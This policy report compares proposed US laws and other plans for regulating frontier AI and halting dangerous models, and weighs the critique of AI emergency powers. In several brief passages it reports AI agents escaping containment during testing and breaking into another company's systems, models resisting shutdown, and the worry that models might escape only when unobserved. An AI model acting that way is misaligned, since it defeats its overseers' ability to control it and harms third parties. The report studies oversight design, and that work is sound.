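By early December 2026, members of Congress had written three bills that would create a permanent AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None is law. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials could act only after an incident. The three newer bills would have outsiders test a model before its release, so that officials could decide whether to allow it.

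Acting earlier means relying on test results and the developer's plans, with no break-in or injury to point to.

The effect of regulatory delay also depends on whether developers need approval before releasing a model. If they do, delay holds up the product, but if they may release it unless officials object, delay can leave a dangerous model on the market.

The bills differ on this point and on who does the testing, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain:

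| Bill | Who tests the models | Rule for release | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer needs approval first | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The model must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |

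### Earlier attempts in Congress

The idea of licensing AI developers predates these bills. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that develop advanced models. Mitt Romney's December 2024 bill would have put a review office in the Commerce Department.

Hawley and Blumenthal returned in September 2025 with a bill that would have made the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories that work on nuclear weapons, the regulator. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), developers could not have put an advanced system on the market until it met the bill's safety criteria. The department would have examined the system's training data and weights, looked for vulnerabilities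 and arranged outside evaluations.

The testing programme was also meant to help Congress design a permanent regulator. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes its purpose as giving legislators "empirical data, lessons, and insights" for federal oversight. The department would have had to recommend a plan for a permanent system within 360 days. The version introduced in the Senate required this plan to analyse, among other things, whether models could copy themselves, scheme or automate AI development. The plan could recommend licensing, and MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes that it could even include nationalisation to prevent or manage superintelligence.

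CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus, in American states and abroad, that developers should be required to adopt and publish safety frameworks. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring this, and legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed them. The December 2026 bills go further because they would let the government stop a model even if its developer had published everything the law required.

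### Three versions of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released in early June 2026. LawAI reports that Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to join.

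The draft would have given CAISI a permanent basis in law, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section-by-Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. CAISI would have licensed independent organisations to audit frontier developers, and the developers would have had to publish safety reports before releasing new models.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry called the auditing regime aggressive and objected to sharing data with the auditors. The penalty was $1 million per violation, less than an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

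Seven weeks later, Trahan and Obernolte introduced the frontier-model part of the draft as H.R. 9925, with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the count included any later "substantial modification", so a developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations on the first training run and 2 × 10²⁵ on such a modification would have crossed the threshold. A company became a frontier developer when it started training a covered model, possibly months before it had a product to sell.

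H.R. 9925 also included an emergency power for the Secretary of Commerce to order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, even one it used only in-house, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. If Commerce had held this power in June, it would not have needed to stretch the export rules to act against Fable 5.

The same essay criticises the bill for doing little to set up the office that would run the system. This matters more now that CAISI has lost some of its independence from the White House. A regulator with weak legal foundations would struggle to block a model the White House wanted on the market, or to approve one the White House opposed.

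Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, wanted to add rules on containing models after the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents escaped while the company was measuring their hacking skill, so a law that requires more tests of dangerous abilities should also require secure places to run them.

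Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, though Trahan says they are still talking.

Without binding federal standards, the revised bill is flexible, which is useful while researchers are still working out how to measure the dangers. But it could recreate a problem from June, when Anthropic had no published rule specifying which flaws would lead to a shutdown. If officials can block a model without first setting a standard, developers may have to guess what will pass.

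### Approval under the MONITOR Act

Schiff's bill has the simplest rule, barring developers from releasing an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice of asking companies to delay or limit releases. A company that refuses such a request today risks an order like the one Anthropic received. A licensing law would give developers a known procedure, and officials would no longer have to rely on an implied threat.

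The regulator would need enough staff to keep up with submissions. If five developers each submitted four models a year and each review took 60 days, three or four reviews would be under way at any time. A backlog could delay harmless products, as well as models that cyber defenders needed. Congress could set a deadline, but if missing it meant automatic approval, as under OpenAI's blueprint, an understaffed regulator would approve models it had not finished checking.

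Requiring approval for release would also do little about models that companies don't release, such as the one that carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Inspectors and growth limits in the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, internally or to customers. Its sponsors published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would also let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Wasil and colleagues had recommended resident auditors in 2024, but those auditors could only have reported dangers.

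A separate emergency power would let officials act against models already in use. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs as saying it would apply when a model posed "a serious and immediate danger". An AI agent attacking a power company would probably qualify. A test showing that a model could help design a virus might not, because the danger would be serious but perhaps not immediate. Officials would then have only the power to block the model's release, which would not help if it were already public.

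The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could have used such a rule to seek its repair costs from OpenAI. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful before an accident, but it doesn't help stop one that is already under way.

The draft's most unusual provision would let CAISI make companies set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing frontier models. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The Institute for Progress had hoped companies would respond to incentives if research sped up too much, but this draft would let officials compel them.

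Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, because an evaluator can check a company's compute before training starts. But, as with compute thresholds, better algorithms could still produce the speed-up that input limits were meant to prevent. CAISI would probably need both kinds of limit, along with the evaluators' access to internal test results.

### Eighteen months without most of the rules

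Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other measures would start 18 months later. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028. For comparison, AI's share of Anthropic's research rose from 1% to 26% in five months.

The delay would give CAISI time to hire evaluators and write standards. New federal rules often take longer than 18 months, and weak standards written in a hurry could be hard to replace.

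This order is awkward for an emergency plan, however, because officials would get the power to halt a model well before they had most of the means to identify which model to halt. Until then, they would depend on voluntary testing, reports to state agencies, and warnings from rivals, as in June. Unless the power to block releases also started early, the Secretary could do nothing about a model that was too dangerous to release but posed no immediate threat.

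Congress could stagger the start dates. The duty to report incidents could begin within weeks, since it requires a form, an office to receive reports and a definition of an incident. CAISI could place its first evaluators at the few companies with the most capable models while it worked on standards for the rest. The AI Kill Switch Act gives CISA only 90 days to write its rules.

### Whether states may go further

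Congress has debated state AI laws for longer than it has debated emergency powers. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November Republicans were circulating new language to block enforcement of state AI laws.

The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI argued that such a broad override would make the bill do more harm than good. The narrower H.R. 9925 would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting by frontier developers. That would probably have kept California from adopting the 48-hour reporting deadline or the licensed auditors that state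 officials recommended in November. California's proposed shutdown power might have survived because it doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories.

Scott Peters, a California Democrat and cosponsor of H.R. 9925, defended the bill as offering uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" in a statement included in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Although a developer can meet every state's reporting deadline by following the shortest, conflicting definitions of an incident do make compliance harder, because one procedure can't always satisfy them all.

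The changes between June and July won over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, had been concerned about the June draft, but in a statement on Capitol Releases called H.R. 9925 the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its narrower override. However, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticised the remaining override and the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

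On September 16 a coalition sent the Senate's leaders a letter, published by ARI (2026), with three main demands: binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, to the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

All three December bills meet the demand on state law. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The revised FRONTIER Act still does not meet the first demand. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting all three demands, though its main evaluators would work for the government. Because it leaves state laws in force, California's and New York's reporting rules would also apply during part of its 18-month wait.

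### Banning systems by their traits

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Under the bill, Congress itself would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with one of several listed "precursor" traits. The bill would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

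A fixed list of forbidden traits has an advantage over the Commerce Department's judgement, because a company can't lobby the Secretary to overlook a trait the law forbids. But the drafters have to choose traits that appear before a system becomes uncontrollable and that ordinary products lack. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the drafters failed to exclude ordinary products. The Institute for Security and Technology had a similar problem, because all seven of its warning signs had already appeared in experiments or products.

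If current models already have a listed trait, the ban works as an immediate halt. That may suit supporters who want a pause anyway, but the ban won't help officials tell a new emergency from the existing state of the technology. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. The SAFE AI Act could produce much the same result through CAISI, which could also relax the limit later without a new law.

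### Prospects

Congress has passed few of its many AI bills. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports dozens in both chambers by mid-September. Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July version of the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

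The Senate moved no faster. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The same week, Stanciuc found no timetable for a vote on that bill, Sanders's ban or Kennedy's emergency button (2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

Democrats take control of the House in January, which should help Trahan, Beyer and Jacobs get hearings. Passing a law is harder because President Trump could veto it, and an override needs two-thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Maloy, who supports it partly because it lets Utah and other states set their own safeguards. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would agree to block states from doing so. If he returns to the FRONTIER Act,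 Trahan may have to offer him some limit on state laws, and could then lose the support of the groups that signed the September letter.

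## How the plans compare: triggers, steps and deciding bodies

If Congress passed both the AI Kill Switch Act and the July version of the FRONTIER Act, two cabinet secretaries could each order the same company to shut down a model, on different grounds. The plans as a whole vary even more in what triggers a response, how mild the first step is, and who decides.

| Plan | Trigger | Lowest to highest rung | Who decides | Limits and review | Status |
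|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone plan | Training compute, from 10²³ operations | Benchmark check to general moratorium | New federal agency | Company can sue for its losses | Proposal, 2024 |
| CAIP's bill | Presidential declaration of an AI emergency | Safety precautions to seizure of weights and general moratorium | President; briefly the administrator alone | One year unless Congress extends it | Model bill, 2024 |
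| Wasil and colleagues | Red lines, not yet chosen | Staff interviews to a halt within 48 hours | Federal government, office not named | None | Proposal, 2024 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A rival nears dominance or loses control of its AI | Espionage to broader hostilities | Each rival government | Ladder made clear in advance | Proposal, 2025 |
| TC260 guide (China) | Ten incident categories, four severity levels | Monitoring to rapid action | Mainly the company | Company assesses its own response | Non-binding guide, 2025 |
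| SB 53 (California) | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Report to $1 million penalty | Attorney General enforces | No power to halt a model | In force |
| California's recommendations | "An emergency" | Report within 48 hours to immediate shutdown | "The state" | Used if a company refuses to contain a system | Recommended, November 2026 |
| Gruetzemacher | Loss of control | Closer monitoring to shutdown of power and production | Highest political level | Lasts until officials verify the threat is gone | Proposal, 2026 |
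| June export order | Reported jailbreak | Informal request, by the government's account, to a licence for all foreign users | Commerce Secretary | No end date; private negotiation | Used and lifted, June 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Covered incident outside testing | Slowing a model to shutdown | Homeland Security Secretary | Reconsideration, then appeals court | Pending in the House |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Disclosure to suspension of a model | Commerce Secretary | Yearly official report on evaluators' independence | Introduced; since revised |
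| Institute for Progress | Levels of automated research, not yet set | Disclosure to incentives | CAISI advises | No commitment to follow the guidelines | Proposal, August 2026 |
| British peers' clause | Compromised network, AI involvement and catastrophic risk | Emergency exercises to shutdown of data centres | Secretary of State | Parliament within seven days; fixes before restart | Proposed amendment, 2026 |
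| Anthropic's October draft | Imminent risk above a harm threshold | Evaluator's report to a court-ordered block | Federal judge | Judge rules before any block | Draft bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Failed standards or "a serious and immediate danger" | Evaluators inside companies to an emergency order | Commerce Secretary | Most measures wait 18 months | Discussion draft |

The plans with the broadest powers tend to have the vaguest triggers. CAIP's bill, the SAFE AI Act and California's recommendations would all allow a halt, but an official would have to judge what counts as an emergency. SB 53 has more precise triggers but doesn't authorize a halt. Drafters have a reason to keep triggers vague, since a precise list will omit dangers that nobody foresaw, but companies can't prepare for a trigger that depends entirely on an official's judgment.

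The two bills with federal shutdown powers also differ in how they would enforce them. The AI Kill Switch Act would fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an order. The House text would also require officials to verify compliance, for example through an audit or on-site inspection. The July FRONTIER Act would set a general penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). It relies on a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write the required rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* traces the Under Secretary's office to a single line in the bill's definitions.

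### Five families of trigger

The triggers fall into five families: training compute or revenue, measured capability, research speed-up, observed behaviour, and harm.

Training compute gives the earliest warning, because developers plan large runs in advance. Developers hold the figures, but cloud providers and data centres can confirm them. A company can stay below the threshold by training more efficiently or, if the law counts only the initial run, by leaving some of the work for later modifications. A revenue threshold gives a much later warning, once a model is on the market. A false alarm does little harm when crossing the threshold only means filing a form, but a ban could shut down a harmless product.

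Capability tests can reveal a danger before a model's release and sometimes during training. The developer usually runs them or chooses which outsiders may. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) warns that these tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do and may miss risks from models with uneven abilities. A developer could exploit this by testing less thoroughly, so a test that finds a dangerous capability is stronger evidence than one that finds none. A false alarm usually delays a release, which also keeps the model from people who would use it for defence.

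Whether a dangerous ability leads to harm depends partly on who can use the model and how well potential victims can protect themselves. Caputo and colleagues therefore want to sort models by the likelihood and severity of harm where the data allow it. In their illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. They think this could work for cyberattacks, because minor attacks will probably come before major ones and existing reporting systems will record many of them. They consider the severity of loss of control much harder to estimate.

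A research speed-up could also trigger a response before any harm occurs, but the company holds nearly all the evidence and can change the figures by reclassifying its work. A company working at ten times the normal speed would make about five months of ordinary progress in California's current 15-day reporting period, and 20 days of progress in the recommended 48-hour period. If the alarm proved false, an inspection would have taken some staff time, while a halt would have penalized the company for being productive.

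Behaviour such as resisting shutdown appears only once a system is running, but possibly before it has hurt anyone. The developer's activity logs are usually the best evidence, and a victim may also have logs. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that mandatory reporting of escapes could lead developers to train models that stop trying to escape, or that try only when nobody is watching. Either way, there would be fewer reports. False alarms would be common, because ordinary products already show some of these behaviours. Isolating one system in response would cause little disruption, but cutting off every customer would cause a lot.

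Triggers based on deaths or financial losses come last. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that often no single party has all the evidence. A developer may see its model give dangerous help but not the injuries that follow, while the people who see the injuries don't know about the model. A company can also dispute that its model caused the harm, or estimate the damage at just below the threshold. These triggers rarely cause false alarms, but they are met only after people have been harmed.

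### The harm thresholds side by side

| Law or proposal | People harmed | Damage | Effect of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | "Serious" harm to property, no figure | Developer must report |
| AI Kill Switch Act | At least 10 deaths | At least $100 million | Report and possible shutdown order |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties, no figure | At least $500 million | Developer must take care to prevent the harm |
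| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | Developer must assess the risk |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | Possible emergency order if the risk is imminent |
| Anthropic's October draft | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | Court may block the model if the risk is imminent |
| Zhang and colleagues | At least dozens of casualties | Billions of dollars | Defines an AI catastrophe |

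Like Anthropic's draft, the July FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives uses SB 53's figures to decide when the government may stop a model. BillTrack50 notes that an order under the act could restrict a model's development as well as its deployment. Under SB 53 itself, a single injury is enough to trigger some reports.

Financial regulators ask for reports at much lower losses. Under the EU's rules on banks' computer systems, which Gomez and colleagues used as a comparison, a loss of more than €100,000 is one of the tests for a major incident. SB 53's damage figure is roughly 10,000 times as high.

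SB 53 also counts only the harm from a single incident. If a flaw in a medical chatbot contributed to one death in each of 60 hospitals, the deaths would pass the threshold of 50 only if officials counted them as one incident rather than 60.

The figures don't specify how likely the harm must be. A 2% chance that a model will help someone kill 10,000 people amounts to 200 expected deaths, four times SB 53's figure.

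### When to involve other countries

Gomez and colleagues propose a procedure for deciding when an AI incident calls for an international response. It has three possible results: escalation, which mobilises other countries; an alert, which offers information or support; and no action. Three findings lead to immediate escalation, even if nobody has been hurt:

- An AI system has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
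- Someone has taken the weights of a model that would make serious misuse much easier, and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained.
- The developer can't confirm that it is able to correct or shut down a system.

For other incidents, officials would score each of ten types of harm, including physical harm and financial loss, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), using the scale in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. A score of 4 or 5 for any type would lead to escalation. Officials would add together related incidents that occurred within 30 to 90 days of one another, depending on the common cause. A lower score could still lead to escalation if the harm is spreading across borders or has permanent effects in other countries.

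A near miss leads to an alert if the harm would have scored at least 4 and the same failure could affect other developers or countries. In one test case, security researchers got into the exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which programs use to log in. Little harm followed because the researchers disclosed the flaw responsibly, but a criminal could have done much more damage.

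Gomez and colleagues tried the procedure on ten cases. Five led to escalation, two to alerts and three to no action. The severity scale worked badly for psychological harm because its higher levels depend on tangible losses. The test also excluded a case of military targeting, although the written procedure excludes no field.

The study identifies three rule designs that are likely to miss serious incidents:

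- **Rules that require confirmed harm.** Most of SB 53's incident categories have this weakness. A developer may know that someone has stolen its weights and never learn what the thief did with them.
- **Rules that consider each incident alone.** At its peak, xAI's Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. One image might score 2 or 3, but the images together did far more harm.
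- **Rules that nobody can test quickly.** The EU AI Act includes breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. Engineers responding to an incident can't easily determine whether one has occurred.

The AI Kill Switch Act mostly avoids the first problem, but American bills often have the third because they rely on words such as "imminent" and "proportionate". *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* (Gomez and Machado) recommends choosing measurable substitutes in advance and testing the rules on real incidents.

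### Three events put to the plans

The plans can be compared by how they would deal with three events. In the first, an unreleased model makes its developer's research ten times faster and harms nobody. In the second, a model under test breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did in July. In the third, researchers find a jailbreak in a released model, and its developer replies that other models can do the same things.

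| Plan | Research speed-up | Intrusion during a test | Disputed jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone plan and CAIP's bill | Permit system might reveal it; emergency powers could stop the work | Emergency powers could stop the model | Licence or permit suspended in an emergency |
| Wasil and colleagues | Interviews reveal it; halt and secured weights, if the law allows | Hotline or auditor might report it; no specific response | No specific response after release |
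| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rival states spy, then may sabotage | Rivals may see a sign of lost control and spy | Not covered |
| TC260 guide | Not covered | Company responds to the cyberattack | Company responds if an attack follows |
| SB 53 | Company's risk summary might mention it; no halt | Officials said July's attack didn't require a report; no halt | Probably no report; no halt |
| California's recommendations | Company discloses compute used for automation; possible cap | Report within 48 hours; shutdown if the company refuses to contain it | Independent tests; shutdown only in an emergency |
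| Gruetzemacher | Not covered until control is lost | Isolate the affected systems | Not covered |
| Export order | Foreign staff lose access; Americans continue | Little effect on the attack | Licence required for foreign users |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No report or order | Report within 15 days and possible order, if the testing exclusion doesn't apply | No report or order |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Disclosures might reveal it; order only for imminent catastrophic risk | Company reports the escape; order on the same condition | Order on the same condition |
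| Institute for Progress | Voluntary figures might reveal it; incentives to move staff and compute | Company reports to the government | Not covered |
| British peers' clause | No power | Shutdown only if the risk is catastrophic | No power unless it compromises a network |
| Anthropic's October draft | Evaluator might notice; block unlikely | Evaluator might notice; judge must find imminent risk | Evaluator reports within 72 hours; judge must find imminent risk |
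| SAFE AI Act | Evaluators notice; CAISI can limit growth | Evaluators notice; order if the danger is serious and immediate | Order on the same condition |

Under SB 53, the only American law in the table already in force, the research speed-up might come to light only through a company's internal risk summaries. The SAFE AI Act would eventually do better, because its evaluators could see the change and an agency could respond. Under Gomez and colleagues' procedure, the speed-up would probably lead to no action, because it has caused no harm and the developer still controls the model.

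The July attack shows that a shorter reporting deadline wouldn't always bring earlier warning. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20 and told the public on July 21. If the deadlines had run from July 20, a 24-hour deadline would also have expired on July 21, New York's 72-hour deadline on July 23 and California's 15-day deadline on August 4.

Officials could have learned of the danger earlier from a near-miss report, because an OpenAI team had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised behaviour in late May. The international procedure might have produced an alert then, if officials had judged that a successful attack would score at least 4. In July the procedure would have called for immediate escalation as long as OpenAI couldn't confirm it could stop the agents.

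A sensible first response to the disputed jailbreak would be to try the same technique on comparable models, which the government could do in a few days. If several models gave the same dangerous help, restricting one of them would protect few people. If only one did, officials could ask its developer to limit that capability while engineers fixed the flaw, and resort to a complete shutdown only if the developer refused. Most of the plans don't require this comparison.

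### Which elements governments have adopted

Governments have mostly adopted measures that give them information. California and the EU require incident reports, and New York will from January 2027. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, and six companies have promised the White House to hire auditors by the end of this year.

Other forms of oversight are only voluntary in the United States. CAISI tests models when developers agree to it, and METR is assessing Anthropic's models and safety practices under an agreement with the company. China requires a security assessment before the release of many public-facing models, but the assessment is not designed for catastrophic risks.

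Reporting and audit requirements have probably spread first because people can support them without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. A legislator who doubts that a model could escape can still accept a rule that any escape must be reported. Halting a model is harder to agree on because the developer and its customers lose money immediately, while the benefit may remain uncertain.

No US law yet requires developers to maintain and test a shutdown capability. Congress hasn't created an emergency power designed for AI, so officials who wanted to halt a model would have to rely on older laws. Licences based on training compute remain a proposal, as do limits on the speed of AI research.

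As of April 2026, Gomez and colleagues had found no binding AI rules that required developers to report a near miss on its own, although British officials have since begun looking for ways to collect such reports. A near-miss rule would be much easier to adopt than a shutdown power, since it would only add a new kind of event to existing reporting systems.

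## The case against treating AI as a security emergency

Governments have been slow to adopt powers to halt an AI model, and some critics think they should not adopt them at all. These critics argue that officials who call AI a security emergency will escape the checks that apply to other policies, learn less from companies and neglect better defences.

### How an issue becomes a security matter

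International relations scholars call this process securitization. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker, usually a political leader, declares that something people value faces a threat to its existence and asks to be freed from the normal rules to save it. The issue is securitized only if the audience, such as a parliament or the public, accepts the claim.

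Securitization theory can't be used to determine whether a threat is real, since a government can ignore a real danger or securitize an imaginary one. Buzan and colleagues accept that securitization is sometimes unavoidable, such as when a country faces invasion. But they regard it as a failure of ordinary politics, because it cuts short the debate in which people could object or propose alternatives.

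By this definition, much of what the plans propose is still ordinary politics. California's legislature debated and passed its incident reporting law like any other. The emergency clause in the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) bill fits the theory much better, because the President would declare a threat and gain exceptional powers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by confidential letter, without trying to persuade an audience.

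Many Americans might accept such a claim about AI. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September 2026 Politico poll in which six in ten adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. But people can hold both views and still distrust the officials who would use emergency powers.

### Powers that officials abuse or keep

Critics of emergency powers argue that officials will use them against opponents and keep them after the danger has passed. President Carter declared a national emergency over the Iran hostage crisis in 1979. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents kept renewing the emergency, and it was still in force more than 40 years later. Congress can end a national emergency only with a resolution that the President may veto, as President Trump did in 2019 when Congress voted to end the emergency he had declared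 at the Mexican border.

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives critics an example from AI. The Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, wanted to use the company's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what followed:

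- On February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would name it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.
- On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.
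- On March 3, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

It was the first such designation of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, which reached opposite conclusions:

| Question | District court in San Francisco, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
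|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic fit the law's definition of a risk? | No | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Did the government retaliate against its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get fair notice? | No, and the government showed no urgency | Yes, with a chance to respond |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that a four-page memo contained the government's entire rationale, and that officials had written it after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. In the memo, they warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access or alter a model once the military had deployed it, and the government dropped the argument. Lin wrote that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish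 critics, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported.

The D.C. Circuit was more willing to defer to the Pentagon. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority relied partly on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which work without remote access and had sometimes stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

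The legal dispute there was over the words "manipulate" and "deny" in a 2018 supply-chain security law. Anthropic argued that Congress had meant hostile acts, such as a foreign spy agency planting faulty code. The majority held that the law covers what a supplier does, whatever its reasons. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford (2026). In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology trade group CCIA shares her concern that a contractor can now count as a security risk for openly enforcing its contract.

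Civil liberties groups from across the political spectrum supported Anthropic. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology filed a joint brief in Washington. In San Francisco, FIRE et al.'s *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026) brought together free speech lawyers, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute. They argued that the government was punishing dissent and that a developer's choices about what its model will say or refuse are protected speech. If courts accepted the second argument, companies might also use it to challenge a genuine safety order requiring them to change how a model behaves.

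Defenders of emergency powers can reply that this was a dispute over a contract, not a response to a dangerous AI system. Lin herself agreed that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers. She also suspended the broadest measures fairly quickly, halting the government-wide ban and the order to contractors on March 26, after 27 days. The government eventually conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for cutting contractors off from Anthropic.

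But by then more than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried, and at least one partner had switched to a competitor. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation, citing "an active military conflict" (MLex, 2026). The Pentagon reaffirmed that designation in June, according to Miller (2026).

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

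### Secret decisions by a few people

An emergency order often relies on evidence that officials won't publish. Critics fear that a President and a few appointees would decide which models the world may use, for reasons nobody else could check. The largest AI companies would gain influence too, because they could negotiate with those officials in private.

In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Christakis writes that the June shutdown reportedly resulted from "a ninety-minute ultimatum on undisclosed evidence". He cites a New York Times report that some officials involved later considered the document that had raised the alarm misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. Independent experts might have pointed this out before the shutdown if officials had shown them the document.

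In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) warns that one-off decisions can gradually become a rule that nobody has debated. A narrow rule would restrict a model only if it gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere. A broader rule would restrict any model with a dangerous capability, which could cover nearly every frontier model. Agencies may drift towards the broader rule anyway, because the narrow one requires them to know what every other model can currently do. Hoefer grants that there is a serious argument for the broader rule, since nobody can take a capability back once it has spread.

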